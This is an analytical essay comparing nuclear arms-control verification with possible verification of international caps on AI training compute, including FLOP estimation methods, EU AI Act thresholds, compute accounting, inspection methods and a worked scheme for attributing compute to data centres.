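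New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits while the United States and Russia worked out a new framework, but Donald Trump turned him down, according to Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. Even if Trump had accepted Putin's offer, neither government could have checked the other's warheads unless the offer also brought back inspections.

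Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement included no steps toward limits. As of December 2026, no negotiations on a successor to New START are under way.

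China's position is unclear. It has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will accept limits on its own smaller force. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Beijing still insists on this, and puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two. But the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement before the meeting omitted this condition. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop their build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and he called deep American cuts "a hard thing".

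Kimball considers the promised dialogue inadequate because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He proposes a freeze in which all five stop enlarging their arsenals, above all their long-range weapons, and pledge to load no more warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check much of the freeze, as they did after 1972. Checking the pledge on missile warheads would require inspectors to return to missile bases, and also to visit those of China, Britain and France, which never joined the START treaties.

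## How is AI training compute measured, and who could check the figure?

For AI, the closest equivalent to New START's count of actual warheads would be a cap on measured compute, the number of operations a training run performed. Data centres have no meter that displays this number, so developers estimate it from the chips they used or from the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain both methods to companies with duties under the European Union's AI Act.

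### Two estimates of one run

The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × seconds of use × utilisation

The model estimate needs only two:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. This formula suits dense transformers, a common design for language models that uses every parameter for every token. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their developers count only the active ones.

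*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, applies the model formula to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100 chips. The model has 405 billion parameters, and the result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A longer calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the short formula's result is about 6 percent too low.

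The same run looks like this from the hardware side:

1. Each H100 has a rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Together, the 16,384 chips could perform 1.62 × 10^19.
2. Language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent of the rated speed. At 40 percent, the chips would perform 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second.
3. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 5.9 million seconds, or about 68 days.

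Large runs usually last two to four months, so the two methods are consistent. But the example assumes the utilisation and derives the duration from the compute total. Meta could take both from its own logs. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the usual ranges would get anything from 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP (60 days at 20 percent) to 1.0 × 10^26 (120 days at 60 percent). The upper figure would double if Meta had used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

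| Input | Who could establish it without the developer |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | The cloud provider, if the developer rents them; an analyst with satellite images, roughly |
| Rated speed | Anyone who knows the chip model and the number format |
| Seconds of use | The cloud provider |
| Utilisation | The cloud provider, roughly |
| Parameters | Nobody, unless the developer publishes them |
| Training tokens | Nobody, unless the developer publishes them |

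Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware estimate for regulators, partly because developers guard their utilisation figures less closely than their model designs and data. They would accept averages instead of a log for every chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, even when analysts must guess some inputs.

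The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and gives its developer extra duties. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The same margin on New START's limit of 1,550 warheads would have been 465 warheads. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. It expects them to record their assumptions.

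According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A government checking a rival state would not have these powers.

### Repeated and abandoned work

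Both formulas leave open which operations belong to the run. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard some of the intermediate results needed for the correction step and calculate them again later. Developers also train versions of a model that they then abandon. The Commission's guidelines do not require companies to count the repeated calculations, or research experiments that contribute only through what people learned from them.

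Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such exclusions invite understatement, because a developer close to a threshold has a reason to move work into exempt activities. They were responding to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that had recommended leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. The Commission also excludes the training of such teacher models.

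The counting rule can determine whether a project exceeds a compute limit. In a hypothetical project, a developer trains two versions of a model at 6 × 10^23 FLOP each, abandons them, and then trains a third at 8 × 10^23. Repeated calculations add 20 percent to each total. A rule that counts only the operations needed for the final version gives 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below a limit of 10^24. A rule that counts the whole project gives 2.4 × 10^24, which is above it.

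Erben and colleagues would leave out the abandoned versions because those versions add more to a developer's general knowledge than to any one model. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a finished model can do. Counting everything has a practical advantage for a treaty, because a verifier who monitors chips can tell that they were in use but not which versions the developer later abandoned. Counting everything would also fit a limit on whole projects better than a limit on single runs.

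Casper and colleagues also make exceptions for open models and data that a developer gets free from others, and for work done only to reduce risks to society. They concede that developers may pass off ordinary improvements as safety work. Erben and colleagues oppose any exemption for safety training, since it often makes a model more capable. As a safeguard, Casper and colleagues want every developer to file an itemised report that justifies each exemption and estimate and that auditors can check.

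### Accounting for every chip-hour

A declared total could be wrong because the declared run did not happen as described, or because the same chips also did undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking for each as a separate task, and finding data centres that a state has hidden altogether as another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as many entries as possible. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

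The share of a site's computation that a verifier must account for depends on the cap and the size of the site. A site running 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the verifier has to account for about 97 percent of those operations. With 100,000 H100s, the share rises to 99.7 percent. The EU's 30 percent margin would be far too wide to rule out a hidden run of that size at either site.

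| Method | What the verifier learns | Readiness | What the inspected side exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Chip-hours for each customer, and roughly how many operations | Usable now, if the record-keeper is honest | The size and timing of a developer's projects |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs secure shared facilities and better tests against faked records | Code, data and the model itself, inside the shared facility |
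| Monitoring network traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | At the design stage; the strongest versions need new hardware | Little at first, more when the operator has to explain the traffic |
| Power sensors | Whether the chips did something other than the declared work | Laboratory tests | Patterns of activity |
| Inspectors on site | The number of chips and, if allowed, the code | Possible now, with consent | Potentially everything in the building |

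### Records and re-runs

Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today, the highest of its four grades of readiness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies apply the hardware formula to each customer and, twice a year, report the totals to the US Commerce Department's export control office or to accredited auditors. The companies would need to share information, because a customer could otherwise split a run among several of them.

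These audits work best when the cloud company has no stake in the result. Erben and colleagues note that some developers and cloud providers are closely linked or belong to the same company. Under a treaty, the government whose compliance was in doubt could also pressure the cloud provider. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both estimates and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. But a developer who reported half the true duration and half the true number of tokens would produce two estimates that agreed.

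Counters inside the chips could replace the operator's records. H100s already track their own operations, but these counters were designed to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no working prototype of a secure version. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature.

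To check a run more thoroughly, the verifier can repeat part of it. The developer hands over the starting point of a randomly chosen stretch of training, with the code and data, and the verifier reruns the stretch on its own chips to see if the result is about the same. Sampling would work much as it did for missiles. If a developer had invented 5 percent of the stretches, checking 60 at random would turn up at least one about 95 percent of the time.

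That calculation assumes a re-run always exposes an invented stretch of training. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to construct convincing records of training that never took place, and they list tests against this as unfinished research. The re-run also needs chips the verifier trusts, in a building that keeps the developer's secrets from leaking. Baker and colleagues propose a small shared facility where the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the developer's side controls the outer room, searches people as they leave and limits how much data goes out. The facility might need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

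Even a perfect re-run of the declared training could miss hidden work. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations, so they do more work than the declared run strictly requires. An operator could therefore pass off hidden work as repetition. At the site with 10,000 H100s, if the verifier had to accept that a tenth of all operations might be repeats, the operator could hide 3 × 10^24 operations, which is three times MIRI's limit.

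### Traffic, electricity and inspectors

Training on thousands of chips requires constant communication between them. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would copy a random sample of this traffic so that the verifier could compare it with the declared work. Capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Simpler devices would capture less of it, and the verifier could not use encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the key.

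*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive approach that monitors only the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that match the data but do not disclose it, and records the time of each. If the verifier later asks, the operator has to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The operator cannot substitute different data afterwards, because the hashes would not match.

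Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to use the network that requires no measurement. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and slow the connections between groups so much that they could not train a large model together. The chips could still answer users' questions in text. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. As with the observable differences in SALT II, a physical feature would show that the equipment can't do the forbidden job. But better methods for training across slow connections would weaken the restriction, which could also block permitted work with images or video.

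Sensors outside the chip can also help detect prohibited training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and set an alarm for any current that differed from the recording. The alarm caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals in which the chip was doing prohibited training, including training he had tried to disguise. It failed without warning when the operator ran training during the initial recording.

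Kimpson's method detects training but doesn't count FLOP, and he tested it on a single chip running a small model. Baker and colleagues would also use power sensors for the count, by estimating the total work and subtracting the work done in declared runs. They expect sizeable errors because the chip's operations have to be inferred from measurements taken outside it. Keeping those errors small might require a sensor for almost every AI chip, or millions of sensors.

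Inspectors are the most commonly proposed way to check compute use. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include reports of compute use, and three include re-running declared work. Inspectors can start without new technology by counting chips, installing cameras, confirming that machines are off and, if the host allows it, reading the code that is running. Scher and Thiergart stress that this access can substitute for technology, but they also think that a state in an AI race might guard its code and models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

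The reviews disagree somewhat about how far off a working system is. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build several independent checks, but that without much more research, operators could probably get around the ones based on chips and sensors. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found that the tools a treaty would need most were the least developed.

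Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that states could control the facilities they know about, because a verifier who is still in doubt can have the power cut. Cutting the power would enforce a ban, since a chip without electricity performs no operations. It is less useful for enforcing a cap, which requires a figure for the compute used by running chips.

### A closer look than at a missile

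Like New START's warhead count, measured compute could come close to the true figure, but a rival could trust it only after inspecting the other side's most sensitive sites in depth. Shared facilities and hashed traffic would let a rival check the figure without seeing secret details, as covers over the reentry vehicles did in missile inspections. Neither method is ready yet for use between rival states.

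Operations are also harder to count than warheads because they leave nothing to count afterward, and better covers would not fix that. A warhead stays on its missile, so an inspector who arrives in June can count one that crews mounted in March. A finished training run leaves only a model and the developer's records, so the verifier has to monitor the chips while they work. Ten visits a year would not be enough, since a site with 10,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit within days.

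## How would a cap work if every data centre had an attributed value?

A government that cannot monitor another country's chips while they run could still count them. It could credit each data centre with a fixed amount of compute, based on the number and rated speed of its chips, and cap the country's total. American export controls already count chips by rated speed, and MIRI's draft treaty uses the same measure to decide which groups of chips need monitoring. No government or published proposal appears to convert rated speed into a yearly amount of training for each data centre, so the formula below and its rules are illustrations.

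### Rated speed in American export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, scores AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but these are half as long, so its score stays the same.

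A chip's total processing performance (TPP) score depends only on its design. An unused H100 scores 15,840, and so does one that has trained models continuously for a year. The strictest US export controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips scoring as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area is high enough, presumably so that makers can't avoid the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

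BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, used TPP to set quotas. It largely exempted 18 allies and kept the existing restrictions on countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries received a fixed allocation. Dividing the quotas by 15,840 converts them into H100-equivalents.

| Quota in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100-equivalents |
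|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

BIS used capacity as a stand-in for training. It estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the biggest models over the next three years, and set the company quotas about twelve months behind that estimate. The quotas limited total installed chips, so a company that had filled its quota could not buy more until the quota rose.

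However, the allocation had large gaps as a cap on a whole country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sold to an approved company counted against the company's quota, not its host country's. A country with ten approved companies could have had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2027, 64 times its own allocation. Chips also stopped counting once their owner lost, damaged, resold or moved them. Under START I, a silo counted until its owner destroyed it by an agreed procedure, so nobody could make room under the limit by reporting a loss.

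Companies never had to comply with the quotas. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Freifeld of Reuters reported in March 2026 that no replacement had appeared and that officials had just withdrawn a draft that set different conditions for orders of up to 100,000 chips and of 200,000 or more. But exporters must still state the total TPP of the AI chips in a licence application, according to federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile and last checked in August 2026.

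Measures of rated speed go out of date. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the United States abandoned an earlier formula because it hadn't kept up with computer design and treated cheap systems built from ordinary processors much like specialised machines that mattered more for national security. TPP, too, has already had to be supplemented with a second measure. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for selling China chips with a TPP below 21,000 only if their memory bandwidth, the speed at which they read and write data, is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) puts these limits at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

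### Sixteen H100s and their memory

MIRI's draft treaty had to add memory to its definition as well. It requires monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) defines as 15,840 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 253,440. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together. MIRI chose this bandwidth threshold because links inside AI data centres are much faster and almost no home or office has an internet connection that fast.

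This left an opening for a developer to train across many small sites. The developer could hide thousands of groups of chips, each just below the limit, in separate buildings and have each group work on a different part of the training data. The draft already prohibited such a network, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

In April 2026 MIRI extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the number of H200s an owner could keep together without monitoring fell from 16 to nine.

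MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI had not yet published the full report. A government might accept double the cost, but it would have more trouble hiding tens of thousands of sites, each needing technicians to set it up and maintain it. The original limit on speed would have pushed a cheater toward chips with more memory, much as SALT I's limit on launchers pushed both sides toward missiles with more warheads.

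### A formula for each data centre

A treaty could convert a data centre's capacity into training compute by multiplying four numbers:

attributed compute = chips × rated speed × days in service × fixed factor

The number of chips is in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would enter as two. An annex could list the value for each chip type, as START I's data memorandum did for missiles. The fixed factor stands for utilisation. The parties would agree on one value and apply it everywhere, so no one would need an operator's logs. With a factor of 1.0, the calculation looks like this:

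1. One H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day.
2. If it runs all year, it performs about 3.2 × 10^22 (3.15 × 10^22 before rounding).
3. A national ceiling of 10^28 FLOP per year therefore allows about 317,000 H100-equivalents.

This limit is strict. BIS would have let a single approved company install about that many chips in one country by 2027. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten link 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If each of those chips equals one H100, China already has about 3.5 times the limit, and American companies own far more.

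If a country did not declare its chips, others could estimate each data centre's value from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one H100-equivalent per kilowatt. If analysts judged from the cooling equipment that a site could draw 300 megawatts, they would credit it with 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost the whole ceiling. Newer chips do more computation per kilowatt, so the parties would have to raise the per-kilowatt value from time to time.

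The choice of factor determines who is disadvantaged by the count. A factor of 0.4, the middle of the usual range for language-model training, would raise the number of allowed chips to about 793,000.

| Actual utilisation | Operations per chip in a year | Counted with a factor of 1.0 | Counted with a factor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3 × 10^21 | 5 times the true figure | 2 times |
| 40% | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.5 times | exactly right |
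| 60% | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.7 times | two-thirds |

With a factor of 1.0, the count is too high for every country, but none can exceed the ceiling without adding chips. The treaty would have to specify the number format, because training in 8-bit numbers would roughly double the possible operations. With a factor of 0.4, the count is about right on average, but a country that ran all 793,000 chips at 60 percent would perform 1.5 × 10^28 operations and still comply.

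The factor matters less than it seems, because the parties also choose the ceiling. A ceiling of 10^28 with a factor of 1.0 and a ceiling of 4 × 10^27 with a factor of 0.4 both allow 317,000 chips. The choice would mainly affect how people read the total. With a factor of 1.0, the total is the most computation the chips could do, while with 0.4 it is a guess at what they probably did.

Whatever the factor, operators who use their chips least would lose the most. A university whose cluster sits idle half the time would use up as much of the allowance as a developer who keeps the same number of chips busy all the time. Operators would so have a reason to run every counted chip as hard as possible, as Lowenthal expected countries to load every missile to its tested maximum.

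A national ceiling also does little to limit the size of any one training run. Thirty-two H100-equivalents at full rated speed would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, so 317,000 of them could complete thousands of such runs in that time. To limit single runs, the parties could apply the formula to each hall, meaning a group of chips on one fast network. Preventing runs above 10^26 FLOP would mean limiting each hall to about 9,600 H100-equivalents, assuming a run lasts at most 120 days. A developer could still exceed 10^26 FLOP by training for longer, or by finding a way to train across several halls.

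### Counting inference halls at a tenth

The biggest overcount would be for data centres that never train large models. Many data centres run finished models to answer questions or generate images for customers, which is called inference. The formula would count their chips as though they spent the whole year training. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to preserve access to today's AI applications, and governments would probably want the same, so there would be pressure to count inference data centres for less.

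Suppose the parties count a hall built only for inference at a tenth of its capacity. A country has 60,000 H100-equivalents in training halls and 400,000 in inference halls.

| | Training halls | Inference halls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents installed | 60,000 | 400,000 | 460,000 |
| H100-equivalents counted | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Attributed compute per year | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
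| Attributed compute if every hall trained | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.26 × 10^28 | 1.45 × 10^28 |

On paper, the country uses less than a third of its ceiling of 10^28. If it converted its inference halls to training, it would be 45 percent over the ceiling. At 40 percent utilisation, its training halls alone would need about 16 months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the inference halls were converted and connected to the training halls, the same run would take about nine weeks.

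The discount would encourage countries to use chips for inference, as START I's discount encouraged them to favour bombers. It would also make a low ceiling easier to accept. If all of China's 1.12 million chips were H100s, China could stay under the ceiling by putting about 890,000 of them in inference halls and keeping 228,000 for training. But unless something limited the discount, a country could fill its allowance with 3.17 million inference chips and convert them to training later.

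The parties could limit this as START I did, by applying the discount only up to a certain number. If it covered each country's first 100,000 inference chips, the country in the table would count 10,000 for those, 300,000 for the rest and 60,000 for its training halls. The total of 370,000 is 53,000 over the limit, so the country would have to give up some chips. That is a large burden for a country that only wanted to serve its own users, and negotiators would probably argue over how many chips get the discount more than over any other number in the treaty.

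### Which features could mark a hall as unfit for training?

A lower count for inference halls makes sense only if something about them prevents training. The best candidate is the network that connects the chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but a finished model usually runs on a small group. Scher and Thiergart's plan would therefore slow the connections between groups of 128 chips, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some limit on network speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the revoked US executive order of October 2023 also used network speed, requiring reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s) and 100 gigabits per second of networking.

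Memory would work less well for telling training halls from inference halls. BIS describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast type on AI chips, as critical to both training and inference at scale, so a hall with too little for training would probably also be poor at inference. MIRI can use memory because it wants to find any cluster large enough to matter, whatever its stated purpose.

Limits on a chip's number format are another possibility, and two of the eight proposals include them. Developers can run many finished models with very short numbers, such as 4-bit ones, but training generally needs longer numbers for at least some of the work. A chip that could handle only short numbers would therefore be fairly good for inference and bad for training. The H100 and the other chips that fill today's data centres also handle longer numbers, and better methods for training with short numbers would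 make a short-number chip more useful for training.

Limiting the connection between a hall and the outside world might also help. Text requires little data: if each of 400,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the hall would send out about 13 gigabits per second, roughly half of what MIRI's definition allows within an unmonitored cluster. A narrow outside connection would keep the hall from training jointly with other sites at any reasonable speed. But it would not stop the hall from training a model by itself, and it would interfere with services that handle video or large files.

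| Feature of an inference hall | Does it prevent training? | Effect on inference | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between small groups of chips | Mostly | Small for text | New network cards, switches and cables |
| Little memory on each chip | Partly | Large | New chips |
| Chips limited to short numbers | Mostly, for now | Small | New chips |
| Narrow link to the outside | Only training across sites | Small for text | A new connection |

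The table suggests a trade-off for existing data centres. Owners can't reverse limits built into the chips, but memory limits don't separate training from inference well, and chips limited to short numbers would have to be bought new. Slow links separate the two much better and could be installed in existing halls, but owners could also remove them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends using total operations or rated speed as the main trigger for a pause in AI development. It considers memory speed and network bandwidth too complex and variable for that, but useful for secondary checks. This objection matters less if network speed is used only to grant a discount, because a hall would count in full unless its owner showed that its network was slow enough. An owner with an unusual or complicated design would get no discount.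 SALT II put the burden on the owner in the same way, since a converted bomber kept counting until it had a visible difference from unconverted ones.

How long a conversion would take depends largely on what the owner had to replace. Suppose the treaty required owners of inference halls to remove and destroy the fast network cards in their servers, as START I required for the old platforms of downloaded Minuteman IIIs. With eight chips per server, the 400,000 chips would be in 50,000 servers. If the cards, switches and cables were already in a warehouse, 200 technicians who each refitted ten servers a day would need 25 days. If the country had to order the equipment first, the work would probably take months. The parties might therefore want to limit stocks of networking equipment too, although ordinary data centres use much of the same equipment.

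Satellite images can show that a bomber's wings have been cut off, but they would not show any of this work, such as new cables inside a building. Unlike most of the observable differences in SALT II, the features that would lower a data centre's attributed value can be checked only from inside.

### When should a converted hall change category?

START I generally let weapons enter the count early and leave it late, and the same approach would suit data centres.

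| Event | Illustrative rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A new hall opens | It counts at its planned capacity once the cooling equipment is in place or the first chips arrive, whichever happens first | Filling a finished hall between reports |
| An inference hall becomes a training hall | It counts in full from the day the first fast network card arrives | Training during the conversion |
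| A training hall becomes an inference hall | It counts in full until inspectors have checked the network | Claiming the discount before doing the work |
| Chips leave a hall | They count there until inspectors see them destroyed or another declared site reports receiving them | "Lost" chips that are still running |
| A hall of a standard design trains a large model | Every hall of that design counts in full unless its network visibly differs from the one that trained | Identical halls with different labels |

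The last rule is based on SALT II's principle of "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" and would strongly affect companies that build many halls to the same plan.

Counting days in service creates a problem that the arms treaties avoided. Suppose the country with 460,000 chips converts all its inference halls to training on 1 October. The chips in those halls count at a tenth for 273 days and in full for 92, for a total of about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Adding 1.9 × 10^27 for the existing training halls gives 6.0 × 10^27, well below the ceiling of 10^28. The country ends the year with 460,000 training chips and no violation, and it would not exceed the ceiling until the following September.

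A limit on the number of counted chips at any moment would close this gap. The country would exceed the limit of 317,000 chips on the day it converted enough halls. The arms treaties worked this way, and so did the BIS quotas on installed chips. The parties would then use the yearly figure in FLOP mainly to explain why they had chosen 317,000.

### Counting chips instead of watching them

To check an attributed total, inspectors would have to confirm how many chips of each type a site had and, for a discounted hall, how the chips were connected. Without discounts, the number of sites to visit would be manageable. If every site had at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and counted in full, a ceiling of 317,000 would allow at most 31 sites. Under New START, the United States inspected Russian forces at about 35. If inference halls counted at a tenth of their value, they could occupy more than 300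 sites of that size under the same ceiling.

A chip inspection would resemble a warhead inspection. When the inspectors arrived, the operator would give them a list of servers and serial numbers, and they would choose which servers to open. As with missiles, a modest random sample would probably expose a widespread false declaration. The inspectors would not need to see any code, data or models, and the chips they counted would probably still be there months later. Inspectors who measured chip use instead would have to account for almost every operation at a large site to rule out a hidden run at MIRI's limit.

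Inference halls would need more attention than training halls, because a well-prepared owner could refit one in 25 days, less than the average gap between New START's inspections of missile and bomber bases. To monitor the halls between inspections, engineers could fit existing hardware with tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that report remotely, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes. These devices can't show what a chip is computing, which is a serious weakness for measuring training. It matters little for checking a discount, because inspectors would only need to know that the links between groups of chips had stayed slow.

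The parties could instead base the discount on what each hall was doing. Monitoring in MIRI's draft starts by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software for detecting AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, and that no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even if all operators were honest, a 5 percent error rate would lead to many false accusations.

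Attribution would still expose some secrets. The UN board warns that basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. But it also says verifiers could check, today or in the near future, the amount of computing capacity and how it is divided between training and inference. Experts disagree much more about checks built into the chips. The board reports estimates that range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility.

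### Could AI verification become as manageable as nuclear verification?

The most direct comparison is in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which studied the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Russian arms limits and the bans on nuclear tests. Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would fall to levels that nuclear arms control had successfully managed. He counts a difficulty as successfully managed if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater one, and the system worked.

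His claim covers rules on training with thousands of specialised chips, where verifiers would check compliance using mechanisms built into the chips. To prepare, he says, researchers would have to develop private, secure and affordable ways to verify hardware. Governments would also have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system with enough authority that they could close its gaps quickly once the political will existed.

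Baker supports the claim by addressing the main difficulties. Governments may not want to disclose their data centres, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspections would cost money and disrupt work, but his rough calculations put these burdens below or close to those that states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation inspections. AI has no comparable verification system to build on, but each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

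Attributed values would make the first preparation easier than Baker assumed. His approach needs chips that can report their own computation, and three years later *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development. Counting chips requires only access, serial numbers and a way to open servers without damaging them. Baker's evidence on disclosure supports this kind of inspection fairly directly, because nuclear inspectors have mostly counted and measured physical objects.

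The second preparation looks harder than it did in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule could have been the kind of incomplete system Baker had in mind. It would have given BIS a running total of the chips licensed to each country, and some companies would have had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre. But the United States was counting chips sold to other countries and would not have opened its own data centres to those countries, and a new administration dropped the rule four months after it was issued. A treaty would need an arrangement that both sides accepted and that survived elections.

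Baker's method also misses the difficulty of handling these problems together, because he compares each one with whichever nuclear system handled it, and no single system handled them all. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian industry, mostly in states without nuclear weapons. New START inspectors visited a rival's military forces, which had no commercial customers. A compute cap would send a rival's inspectors into commercial data centres that both governments regard as important to national security.

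His cost comparison also leaves out the cost of overcounting, because he was not considering a cap of this kind. The United States lost little when START I counted an empty Peacekeeper silo as ten warheads, since nobody wanted to use the silo for anything else. But an H100 in a hospital's data centre that counts as a full-time training chip uses up room under the cap that someone would pay for. Attribution makes inspections cheaper partly by shifting the cost to the owners of chips that never train anything, and the inference discount is meant to give some of it back.

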